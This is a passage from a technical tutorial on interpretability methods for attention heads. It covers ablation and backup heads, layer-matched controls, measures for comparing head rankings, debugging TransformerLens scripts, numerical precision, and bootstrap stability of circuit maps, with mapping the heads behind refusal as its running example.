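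Backup heads can hide much larger effects. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a second adds nothing until the first is removed, when it adds 1.8. Removing only the first head lowers the logit difference by 0.2, and removing only the second doesn't change it. Removing both lowers it by 2, ten times the sum of the separate effects. A ranking based on single-head ablation would put both heads near the bottom.

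Researchers therefore need to test groups as well as single heads. Pinier and colleagues zeroed heads in Llama-3.1-70B cumulatively, starting with those with the highest patching scores. After they had zeroed 125 heads, or 2.4% of the model's heads, accuracy had dropped from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A group test can still miss backups outside the group. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. To find backups, the researcher can ablate the group and rescore the remaining heads. Any head whose contribution rises may be compensating. Ablating everything outside the circuit is a different test. It removes the backups too, so it shows what the selected heads can do without them.

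The effects of disabling heads do not simply add up, even when the heads are chosen at random. When Jiao and colleagues disabled five random heads, accuracy fell by less than 1% relative to the unmodified model in all four models they tested. With ten heads it fell by 4.2% to 4.9%, at least five times as much. This may be because a model can compensate for a few missing heads more easily than for many. Accuracy also scores each answer only as right or wrong, so small losses in the logits might not change any answers until they accumulate.

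### Controls for general damage

Removing random heads also harms a model, so a large effect does not by itself show that a ranking found the right heads. The effect should be compared with that of removing random heads from the same layers. If the selected set has three heads in layer 12 and five in layer 20, each control set should also have three unselected heads from layer 12 and five from layer 20.

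Results from Pinier and colleagues illustrate why comparisons between groups of heads should match their layers. They identified "novelty heads", which attend to the element that appears only once in a pattern. Removing the 800 heads that best fit this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered it to below 50%. But in another experiment, removing just 130 novelty heads, chosen to match the layers of a different group as closely as possible (mostly layers 16 to 35), lowered accuracy by 15 points. The heads' location in the network probably mattered a great deal, and Pinier and colleagues say that layer-matched controls would help separate the effect of a head's layer from that of its function.

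The number of control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected heads were no more important than random ones, they would still do more damage than every one of $n$ random sets with probability $1/(n+1)$. That probability is 17% with five sets, the number Pinier and colleagues used for most comparisons, and 1% with 99 sets.

Researchers should also check that removing the heads leaves unrelated abilities intact. Pinier and colleagues removed novelty heads and tested eight tasks, including prose, retrieval and working out what a pronoun refers to. On seven tasks, this reduced performance less than removing random heads did, and on prose the reduction was within the range for random heads. They also used attribution patching to rank heads separately for each task, and removing the top-ranked heads sharply reduced performance. This second test was needed because, if no ablation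 could reduce performance on a task, good performance after removing novelty heads would not show that the ability was intact.

General damage to the model can easily look like a change in refusal. A model that can no longer produce sensible text may give refusal and compliance tokens similar logits, which moves the refusal logit difference towards zero. On harmful prompts, this would look like a loss of refusal. Measuring harmless prompts as well helps to identify the damage, because there it would raise a negative logit difference towards zero, as if the model had become more inclined to refuse. The researcher should also compare the model's prediction error on ordinary text before and after the intervention.

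### Errors and different questions

Two methods estimate the same quantity only if they alter the same heads, at the same positions, in the same direction, with the same replacement, and measure the same output. If all of these match and the results still differ, at least one result is in error; otherwise, both may be correct.

| Methods that disagree | What the gap means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
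| Attribution and activation patching, same set-up | Error in the estimate | Patch the head directly |
| Noise and a matched prompt | Possibly an error, if noise disrupts the model | Use the matched prompt |
| Removing and inserting a head's output | Necessity differs from sufficiency | Report both |
| Zeros, averages and other prompts | Each removes different information | Describe the replacement exactly |
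| Direct logit attribution and patching | A direct effect differs from a total effect | Keep both scores |
| Single heads and groups | Heads interact or compensate | Test both |

Integrated gradients is a refinement that averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. It can fall into either category. If only one head's output is moved, the average approaches that head's exact patching effect as the steps get smaller, and any remaining gap is an error. EAP-IG, the version common in circuit studies, moves all the activations together because this takes much less compute. Zhang and Wang point out that it therefore measures something different, and more steps will not make it match activation patching.

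In the two-head example, when both heads move together from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives each head a score of ½ whether the later layers need both heads or either one is enough, so the two arrangements get identical maps. Patching in both directions distinguishes them.

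## Comparing the maps that two scripts produce

When two researchers' scripts for the same scoring method give different lists of heads on the same model, the researchers should first check that both scripts read the same prompts. If each script draws its own prompts, sampling would also make the lists differ. If the lists still differ on the same prompts, the researchers need to measure the disagreement and find the step that causes it.

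### Overlap between two lists

Say the model has 1,024 heads, as Llama-3.1-8B does, and each script lists its top 20. If 14 heads appear on both lists, the top-k overlap is 14/20 = 0.70. The Jaccard index divides the shared heads by all the heads on either list. Each list has six heads that the other lacks, so the index is 14/26 = 0.54. For two lists of length $k$ with $s$ heads in common, it is

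$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}.$$

| Shared heads, out of 20 | Top-k overlap | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A Jaccard index of at least 0.8 therefore needs 18 shared heads out of 20. Both measures ignore the order of the heads and the sizes of their scores.

The Jaccard index also depends on the lengths of the lists. If one list has 10 heads and the other has 40, the index cannot exceed 10/40 = 0.25, even if the longer list contains every head in the shorter one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a median Jaccard index of 0.04 between pairs of circuits mapped for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings. But the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and in about 18% of pairs one circuit had 10 edges and the other 10,000,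 which limits the index to 0.001. The low median therefore partly reflects differences in circuit size.

### Comparing whole rankings

Rank correlations compare the order of all the heads. If $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s two ranks and there are $n$ heads, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. Kendall's correlation takes every pair of heads and asks whether both scripts put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, it is

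$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

A third measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), gives more weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for incomplete lists with only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines. It takes $A_d$, the fraction of heads shared by the two top-$d$ lists, at every depth $d$ and computes a weighted average:

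$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

The researcher chooses $p$, a number between 0 and 1. A smaller $p$ concentrates the weight nearer the top.

The table shows how these measures respond to three hypothetical changes in a ranking of 1,024 heads.

| Change in the second ranking | Jaccard, top 20 | Spearman | Kendall | RBO, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 in reverse order | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.25 |
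| Top 20 swapped with the next 20 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.07 |
| Top 20 unchanged, other 1,004 reversed | 1 | −0.89 | −0.92 | 0.97 |

In the second row, the two top-20 lists have no heads in common, yet Spearman's correlation is almost perfect because 984 of the 1,024 heads have the same rank in both maps. In the third row, the selected heads are the same, but both correlations are strongly negative. This is a more extreme form of what probably happened in Llama-3.1-70B.

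RBO depends heavily on $p$. The first ten depths receive 65% of the weight at $p = 0.9$, while the first twenty receive 64% at $p = 0.95$, so $p = 0.95$ suits a top-20 map better. Researchers should choose $p$ before seeing the results and report it.

*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) points out that rank correlations need both rankings to contain the same items. If a researcher has only the two top-20 lists and calculates Spearman's correlation on the 14 shared heads, the result leaves out the 12 heads that appear in only one list. RBO can handle truncated lists by giving a range of possible values. At $p = 0.9$, two identical top-20 lists have an RBO between 0.97 and 1, however the remaining heads are ranked.

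The code that calculates the measure can also cause a difference. Corsi and Urbano found that one popular RBO program used equations modified to handle ties, which made its results wrong for rankings without ties. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides reference implementations of RBO and related measures.

None of these measures would detect a script that doubles every score, because doubling leaves the order unchanged. Researchers should therefore also plot one script's scores against the other's. The points should lie on the line y = x, and researchers should compare the largest vertical distance from that line with the expected rounding error.

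### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two random lists of $k = 20$ heads out of $n = 1{,}024$ would share 20 × 20/1,024 = 0.39 heads on average, and about a third of such pairs would share at least one. Sharing 14 is 36 times that average. The average Jaccard index for two random lists is about $k/(2n-k)$, or 0.01.

Overlap between real lists can be well above this baseline and still be small. Mahale's circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.14, about 45 times the chance level at the median circuit size, but the median pair shared only 4% of its edges.

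Uniform chance is a low bar because a script that finds only the right layers will beat it. Suppose each list has five heads in each of layers 12 to 15, and each layer has 32 heads. If the scripts chose at random within those layers, they would still share $5 \times 5/32 = 0.78$ heads per layer, or 3.1 in total. In general, if the lists have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ heads, the expected number of shared heads is

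$$c = \sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell b_\ell}{n_\ell}.$$

Simulating the baseline shows its spread as well as its average. For each layer, the simulation draws $a_\ell$ heads at random for one list and $b_\ell$ for the other, then counts how many heads the complete lists share. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how often random lists overlap as much as the observed ones. In the example, the standard deviation of the simulated overlap is about 1.5. An overlap of four heads would be ten times the uniform baseline but ordinary for random lists with the same number of heads in each layer. An overlap of 14 would still be far above chance.

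A chance-corrected score puts this on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is complete agreement:

$$\frac{s - c}{k - c}.$$

For 14 shared heads, the score is 0.69 with the uniform baseline and 0.64 with the layer-matched one. With the uniform baseline, the score equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters.

The correction matters most when someone reports the percentage of heads that both scripts classify the same way. The two lists in the example agree on 98.8% of the model's heads, but two lists with nothing in common would still agree on 96.1%, because most heads would be on neither list. Mahale found a similar problem when comparing which test examples two circuits got right. The circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, so almost all the agreement was what their overall success rates would produce by chance.

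Matching layers tests only whether the scripts agree on heads within the same layers. The maps may still overlap for other reasons. For example, a head with long output vectors may score highly for almost any behaviour. The researcher can check for this by mapping an unrelated behaviour with the same scripts. If a refusal map shares 12 of its top 20 heads with a map of subject–verb agreement, then 14 shared heads between two refusal maps is weak evidence that either has found anything specific to refusal.

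The random baseline must also match the real maps in size. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominated and how many components it used, then measured how often two statements differed. Pooled over all sizes, 73% of pairs of real circuits differed, compared with 68% of random pairs, so the real circuits looked less stable than chance. With size held fixed, 27% of real pairs differed, compared with 42% of random pairs. Pooling made the random circuits look more stable because random sets of 1,000 edges or more touch every component in the model and so all produce the same statement.

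### Borderline heads and the choice of cutoff

When two heads are nearly tied at the cutoff, a tiny change in their scores can swap them. In a top-20 list, one swap lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.90. Six swaps would leave only 14 heads in common, even though the scores had hardly changed.

Plotting the overlap at several cutoffs helps show whether this has happened. In the table, two hypothetical pairs of scripts share the same number of heads at a cutoff of 20 but have very different problems.

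| Cutoff | Shared heads, first pair | Shared heads, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 | 20 |
| 50 | 48 | 33 |

The two lists in the first pair have the same top ten heads, and most of the heads missing from either list's top 20 appear in its top 30. This suggests that several heads are nearly tied around 20th place. The lists in the second pair differ even in the top five, so rounding is unlikely to explain the difference. Pinier and colleagues reported the overlap between their two patching methods at three cutoffs, which gives readers much of this information.

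The comparison needs a rule for exact ties because the rule can change the measured overlap. If the same 18 heads are clearly in the top 20 in both scripts and the same four tie for places 19 to 22, breaking the ties by head number gives identical lists. Breaking them at random, separately in each script, would give 19 shared heads on average. Corsi and Urbano showed that breaking ties by item number inflates similarity in this way. Their version of RBO for comparing a ranking with a reference averages over every order of the tied items, which avoids both the inflation and the noise of a random choice. They also developed a version for when neither ranking is a reference, as is usual with two scripts.

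### Finding the first stage that differs

After ruling out rounding, the researcher can run both scripts on one short prompt, save the result of each stage, and compare the results in order until the first difference. Later stages may differ only because their inputs do. After fixing the difference, the researcher should repeat the comparison from the first stage, because the difference may have masked a second bug.

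This test should use a batch size of 1 and float32, a 32-bit number format that keeps about seven significant digits. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three. The limits below are rough estimates based on the precision of the two formats, so a researcher should tighten them if two runs of a correct script agree more closely.

| Stage | What to compare | Agreement to expect |
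|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | The full string after the chat template | Exact |
| Tokens | Token numbers, padding mask and scored position | Exact |
| Logits | Log-probabilities, and the refusal logit difference | About 0.001 in float32; a few tenths in bfloat16 |
| Head outputs | Each head's vector at the scored position | Relative error of about 0.01% in float32; a few per cent in bfloat16 |
| Scores | Each head's score on one prompt | As for logits |
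| Averages | Each head's mean over the same prompts | No worse than the worst single prompt |
| Selected heads | The final list | Exact, except for near-ties |

To make the last row precise, suppose no score differs between the scripts by more than $\varepsilon$. Then two heads can swap places only if their scores are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. A swap across a wider gap must come from the selection code.

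If the logits already differ, the fault lies in the input or in the way a script loads or runs the model. TransformerLens is a widely used library for reading and editing activations inside language models. Its guide *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists matching points in TransformerLens and the original model code from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, from the embedding through each layer to the logits. The first point where the two disagree shows where the bug is. For example, if a layer's queries, keys and values are close but the logits are wrong everywhere, the guide suggests first checking for mismatched settings in the rotary position encoding, which gives the attention heads information about how far apart tokens are.

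If the logits match but the scores do not, the model is running correctly and the fault is in the analysis. The researcher can then pass one script's saved head outputs to the other script's scoring code. If the scores now agree, the scripts must differ in how they extract the outputs.

### Prompts, tokens and positions

Printing the full strings reveals a missing chat template, but other input errors appear only in the token numbers. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the older loading class adds a start-of-text token by default when it receives text, but not when it receives token numbers. If a chat template has already added that token, a script that passes the text gives the model two, while a script that first converts the same text to token numbers gives it one.

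Padding is another common problem. To process prompts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which the older TransformerLens class puts on the right by default. If a five-token prompt shares a batch with an eight-token prompt, a script that reads the last position of each row will read a dummy token for the shorter prompt. When harmful prompts tend to be longer, the script will misread more of the harmless ones, which can create a false contrast between the two groups. Padding on the left puts every prompt's last real token in the same position, but the script must still mask the dummy tokens and number the positions correctly. Either arrangement can be tested by scoring the shortest prompt alone and then in a batch with the longest, since its two scores should match up to rounding.

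The refusal and compliance lists should also match as token numbers, not just as words.

### Weight processing in TransformerLens

Two scripts can produce different maps because they use different versions of TransformerLens. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced a new method for loading models, the TransformerBridge. The old method modified a model's weights by default, whereas the new one keeps the original weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Code updated to version 3.0 without that call may run normally but give different scores.

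One of the modifications folds the final normalisation's weights into the unembedding matrix. In the three-head example, where the true logit difference is 3.0, the sum check catches two errors in handling these weights. If a script written for folded weights is given the originals, its component scores sum to 2.0. If a script multiplies by the normalisation weights itself but is given a model in which they are already folded, it applies them twice and the scores sum to 5.0.

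TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* advises turning on weight processing for direct logit attribution and describes attributions from the original weights as "wrong". This is true for scripts that assume folded weights, but a script that applies the normalisation weights itself can get correct attributions from the original weights.

Other modifications can make a correct script look wrong. Centring the unembedding changes individual logits but not log-probabilities or logit differences, so scripts should be compared on one of those two measures. In models such as GPT-2, TransformerLens also centres each vector that a component writes to the residual stream, by subtracting the mean of the vector's coordinates. This changes the head outputs but not the model's predictions, because GPT-2's normalisation already removes that mean. Llama's normalisation doesn't remove it,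 and according to the documentation this centring should be turned off for models of that type.

Two correct scripts can produce different maps because they handle value biases differently. In GPT-2, each head adds a constant vector to the values it mixes. Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, this adds the same vector to its output on every prompt. TransformerLens moves these constants from the heads to a single bias for the layer. Suppose (1, 0, 0) of head A's output (3, 1, 0) comes from this constant. A script using the original weights gives A a score of 2.5, while one using the processed weights gives it 1.5. Its contrast is 0.2 either way, because the constant is the same on harmful and harmless prompts. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant if the script uses the original weights, but leaves it in place if the script uses the processed ones.

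A researcher can test whether processing explains a difference by calling the compatibility function with `no_processing=True`, which restores the old activation names but keeps the original weights. If the scripts then agree, processing was the cause. Without that argument, the function changes the loaded weights until the model is reloaded, so the same notebook cell can give different results before and after the call.

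### Splitting attention into heads

Hugging Face models often compute all the heads in a layer together, so the script has to separate them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads' mixed values form one row of 4,096 numbers, with 128 consecutive numbers for each of the 32 heads. A script that arranges them in the wrong order can assign every 32nd number to the same head. The scores would still add up to the layer's total because each number is counted once, so the usual sum check would pass even though every score was wrong.

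A better test is to copy the model and, in the copy, zero the part of the output matrix that belongs to one head. Both scripts should then give that head a score of exactly zero, and no other head in the layer should lose its output. The test also catches scripts that number heads from 1 instead of 0. If one script's layer numbers are off by one, the overlap between the maps jumps when the researcher shifts one map by a layer.

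Llama-3.1-8B also uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Each layer has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 3 share the first set, heads 4 to 7 the second, and so on. A script that assigns sets to heads by cycling through the eight in order gives head 1 the values that belong to heads 4 to 7. A script that patches the shared values changes four heads at once and has only 256 units to rank, so its map cannot match one that scores all 1,024 heads separately.

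### Rounding and batch size

Rounding differences can be large in bfloat16. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range can each be off by 0.06 from rounding alone. If a script measures the effect of patching a head as the change between two such logits, it may miss an effect of 0.02. Ties between logits also become common. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why does generate in LlamaForCausalLM give me slightly lower logits than \_\_call\_\_?*, a user found two candidate tokens with a logit of exactly 20.875, and the choice between them affected the rest of the text.

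Even in the same number format, a model's logits can depend on how it was loaded. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) compares loading a small model, SmolLM2-135M, directly in bfloat16 with converting it after loading. The logits differed, and the author did not know why. One possible reason is that converting after loading also rounds internal tables, such as those for position encoding, that direct loading leaves in float32.

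Batch size can have a similar effect. In another forum thread, *Why do the value of logits change*, a user ran a single prompt through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran batches of two and three identical copies. The logits changed in bfloat16. The differences disappeared in float32, though they may only have become too small to notice, since float32 also rounds. According to Thinking Machines, changing the graphics card or PyTorch version can also change the result. Storing the keys and values of earlier tokens and processing the prompt in pieces can change it too, if the attention code then groups its additions differently.

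These differences matter much more for complete answers than for a first-token score, because a model feeds each token it chooses back into its input. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Richard Feynman's birthplace, with 992 answers continuing with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With code that keeps the order of addition fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Two scripts could therefore agree closely on the refusal logit difference while a judge labels some of their longer answers differently.

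Researchers often generate those answers with separate, faster software such as vLLM. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user reports that vLLM's log-probabilities are "quite far off" from Hugging Face's for the same model. A study that takes its refusal labels from vLLM and its head scores from Hugging Face should check that the model refuses the same prompts in both.

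Some architectures amplify rounding errors. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many MLP blocks, so a tiny change can send it to a different block. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half-precision tests of Mixtral, one such model, logit errors relative to the original code had a standard deviation of about 0.002. These errors are small compared with a typical refusal logit difference, but they could reorder heads that are nearly tied.

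### Averages and selection

When the scores match on every prompt but the averages do not, the scripts are probably weighting the prompts differently. Suppose a script processes 100 prompts in batches of 32, averages each batch, and then averages the four results. The last batch has only four prompts but gets a quarter of the weight, so each of those prompts counts for 6.25% of the final average instead of 1%. Changing the batch size would then change the map by far more than rounding could, which may lead the researcher to blame the hardware. Saving the score for every prompt and averaging once at the end avoids this.

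The scripts may also drop different prompts, for example because one removes duplicates or harmful requests that the model answered. If the averages match and only the lists of heads differ, the remaining code to check is the code that sorts and selects heads. One script may sort by absolute value, sort in ascending order, include heads with negative scores, or use a threshold where the other uses a fixed number of heads.

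### Agreement on the same mistake

Two scripts that agree may both be wrong. If both use the same function to split a layer into heads, an error in that function affects both maps equally, and every measure of agreement is still perfect. Such errors are harder to find than ones that stop the program. Mahale found that one of seven documented scoring objectives in a published circuit library failed with an error message in all 220 attempts on the indirect-object task, whereas a silent error would have produced 220 plausible-looking circuits.

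A positive control tests a script on a case where the researcher already knows the answer. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is the obvious choice. Direct logit attribution should give high positive scores to the name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and strongly negative scores to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues found lower the correct name's logit. A script that reverses the sign or the head order would fail this test. Zhang and Wang check their correction to attribution patching in a similar way, by measuring how well it recovers the heads in the published indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits.

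Passing on GPT-2 leaves much of a refusal script untested, because GPT-2 has no chat template or grouped-query attention and normalises its residual stream differently from Llama. The researcher can instead plant a known effect in the chat model. The simplest place is a head in the last layer, where no later head can respond. On harmful prompts only, the researcher adds the vector

$$v = \frac{\rho}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

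to that head's output at the scored position, where $d$ is the refusal-minus-compliance vector and $\rho$ is the normalisation scale. With the scale held at its original value, the head's direct logit attribution on harmful prompts should rise by exactly 1, and so should its contrast. In the three-head example, $v$ is (0.8, −0.4, 0), and adding it to head C raises its score from −2.0 to −1.0. If the script recalculates the scale, the rise will differ.

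Someone other than the script's author should choose the head and write the code that edits it. Otherwise both pieces of code could contain the same mistake about which numbers belong to which head, and the script would find the planted edit in the wrong place every time.

A planted head can reveal errors in the code but not in the prompts. If both scripts read a file in which the harmful prompts are longer than the others, both can find the planted head and still list a head that responds only to length. Detecting that error requires independently collected or matched prompts.

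## Rerunning with new prompts, seeds and settings

Two correct scripts that use the same prompts should give the same map, but new prompts change every average a little and can drop heads near the cutoff from the map. A researcher can estimate how often this happens by resampling the prompts already scored, without collecting more.

### Bootstrapping a map of heads

The bootstrap treats the prompts in hand as a stand-in for the source they came from. It starts from a saved table of scores, with a row for each prompt and a column for each head:

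1. Draw $N$ rows at random from the $N$ in the table, putting each row back before the next draw. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Average each head's scores over the drawn rows and rank the heads.
3. Apply the selection rule and record which heads make the list.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

Each head then has a selection frequency, the share of redraws in which it makes the list, and a rank interval, the range that holds the middle 95% of its ranks. Redrawing from saved scores takes seconds because the model does not run again. However, the researcher must recompute anything that came from the prompts, such as a refusal direction or an average used for ablation, because keeping it fixed across redraws would make the map look more stable than it is.

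Suppose a top-ten list has its cutoff near 0.209 and every head's average has a standard error of 0.02. A head that averages 0.25 will make the list in about 98% of redraws, one that averages 0.210 in 52%, and one that averages 0.19 in 17%. A map of only the top ten would include the first two heads without showing that the second is much less stable, and would omit the third. The 52% reflects how close the second head's average is to the cutoff, not the probability that the head matters to refusal.

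The researcher should keep matched pairs and rewordings of a request together when bootstrapping, as when splitting prompts. Otherwise the bootstrap counts near-copies as independent evidence and understates the variation.

The bootstrap also can't reveal a confound such as prompt length, because every redraw shares it. A head that responds only to length could have a selection frequency of 100%.

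### How many prompts it takes to separate two heads

Suppose the true averages of two heads are $m$ and $(1-\delta)m$, and each score has standard deviation $cm$. If the two scores are independent, the difference between their averages over $N$ prompts has a standard error of $cm\sqrt{2/N}$. Setting the true difference, $\delta m$, equal to two standard errors gives

$$N = \frac{8c^2}{\delta^2}.$$

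| Difference between the heads | Deviation half the mean | Deviation equal to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 prompts | 3,200 prompts |
| 10% | 200 | 800 |
| 20% | 50 | 200 |

With this many prompts, the two heads will come out in the right order in about 98% of samples. A researcher needs about twice as many to be 80% sure of seeing a gap larger than two standard errors. By the same formula, the 100 pairs in JailbreakBench are enough to order two heads this reliably only if the heads differ by at least 14%, or 28% if the standard deviation equals the mean.

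These figures assume that the two heads' scores are independent, but a script scores both heads on the same prompts, and some prompts may raise both scores. A correlation of $\rho$ between the scores multiplies the required number of prompts by $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.8$, separating heads that differ by 5% takes 160 or 640 prompts instead of 800 or 3,200. The correlation can also be negative, for example if one head does more on the prompts where the other does less. At $\rho = -0.5$, the numbers rise to 1,200 and 4,800.

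### How much published circuits change

Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped edge circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is further trained to follow instructions. They used the indirect-object task, Greater-Than, and subject–verb agreement, where the model must match the verb to a singular or plural noun.

Some of the instability comes from the scores themselves. In GPT-2 small, an edge's score from edge attribution patching, the fast gradient estimate, often had a standard deviation larger than its mean. For exact effects, the standard deviation was about half the mean. By the formula above, a ranking based on these estimates would need more than four times as many prompts as one based on exact effects.

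The researchers then redrew each dataset 100 times and repeated the whole procedure with EAP-IG. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
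| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The overall averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average covers fewer cases because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple. On the five combinations with all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively.

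Méloux and colleagues interpret the gap between the bootstrap and the other two conditions as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable under a change of prompts than the individual edges are under sampling noise. But a new dataset contains sampling noise too, so one of the same size should change the circuit at least as much as a bootstrap redraw does. The circuits' error rates also suggest that the conditions differed in some other way. On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Redrawing the same prompts could hardly cause so large a difference, but smaller or different starting datasets could.

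The error rates also show that a stable circuit can match the full model poorly. In the two Llama models, the agreement circuits had bootstrap indices of 0.66 and 0.69, among the highest in the table, but they disagreed with the full model on 75% to 80% of prompts.

### Small circuits and the 0.8 threshold

Many of these circuits are tiny. When the researchers tried different settings on GPT-2 small's agreement task, all but one of the circuits had a single edge, so the perfect score of 1.00 probably means every redraw produced the same edge. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits found under seven settings had between 3 and 33 edges.

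Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap redraws. Only the GPT-2 agreement circuit passes. The threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. A list of 20 heads can lose two and still pass, but two seven-edge circuits that differ by one edge have an index of 0.75. Even if no pair of seven-edge circuits differed by more than one edge, over a fifth of the pairs would have to be identical for the average to exceed 0.8.

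With enough prompts, the averages settle and almost any procedure will pass, including one with confounded prompts. A map that fails with 50 prompts may just need more. The index is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts and the length of the list. It also gives every edge equal weight, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that appear only in some runs, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Selection frequencies would show such a core directly.

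### Changing the settings

Settings can matter more than the prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues compared each of the seven circuits with the median circuit, which had 28 edges. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.086, for a circuit of 10 edges, so that circuit must share exactly three edges with the median one.

The procedure for the 10-edge circuit took each edge's median score over the prompts instead of the sum, and it replaced activations with those from the altered prompt instead of with an average. Changing only the replacement activations gave a 16-edge circuit, and its index of 0.571 means all 16 edges belong to the 28-edge circuit. The switch to the median therefore caused most of the disagreement.

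Ranking heads by their median contribution instead of their average can move a head that acts on every prompt above one that acts strongly on only some. A head that contributes 2 on 30% of prompts and nothing on the rest has an average of 0.6 and a median of 0. A head that always contributes 0.5 has an average and median of 0.5, so it ranks second by average but first by median.

Some indices are low only because the circuits differ in size. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, one setting produced a 448-edge circuit, and its index with the seven-edge median circuit was 0.016. Since 7/448 rounds to 0.016, the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one.

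Méloux and colleagues also altered prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of around 0.2. They point out that changing the strength changes the question being studied, since different components may carry small and large disturbances. They recommend reporting results over a range of strengths.

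### Different templates, different circuits

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) made a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise in the single-prompt circuits cannot explain the difference in overlap by itself, because it would have reduced the overlap within the groups too.

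The templates require the model to do different things, which could account for the two groups. In "The doctor from the cities", the verb must agree with the first noun, so the model has to carry the information that it is singular to the end of the phrase. In "The doctors that the pilot", the verb must agree with the last word, so that information is already at the end.

This seems to conflict with the index of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If $w_t$ is the share of prompts that use template $t$, and $\mu_t(h)$ is head $h$'s average score on that template, the overall average is

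$$\hat S(h) = \sum_t w_t\,\mu_t(h).$$

Averaged circuit maps can be stable even when the model uses nearly separate circuits on different prompts, provided the mix of templates stays the same. Suppose head P scores 1 on template A and 0 on template B, head Q does the reverse, and a map includes heads with an average score above 0.3. On any dataset split evenly between the templates, both heads average 0.5, so every map includes both, although no single prompt uses both. If 80% of the prompts use template A, Q's average falls to 0.2 and the map excludes it.

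The two studies also tested different things. Wu and colleagues' clearest example came from agreement prompts, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. A paraphrase can also change a prompt's words without changing its grammar. Wu and colleagues cite the 2025 version of Méloux and colleagues' paper for the claim that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but in the 2026 version paraphrasing gave the highest average agreement of the three conditions.

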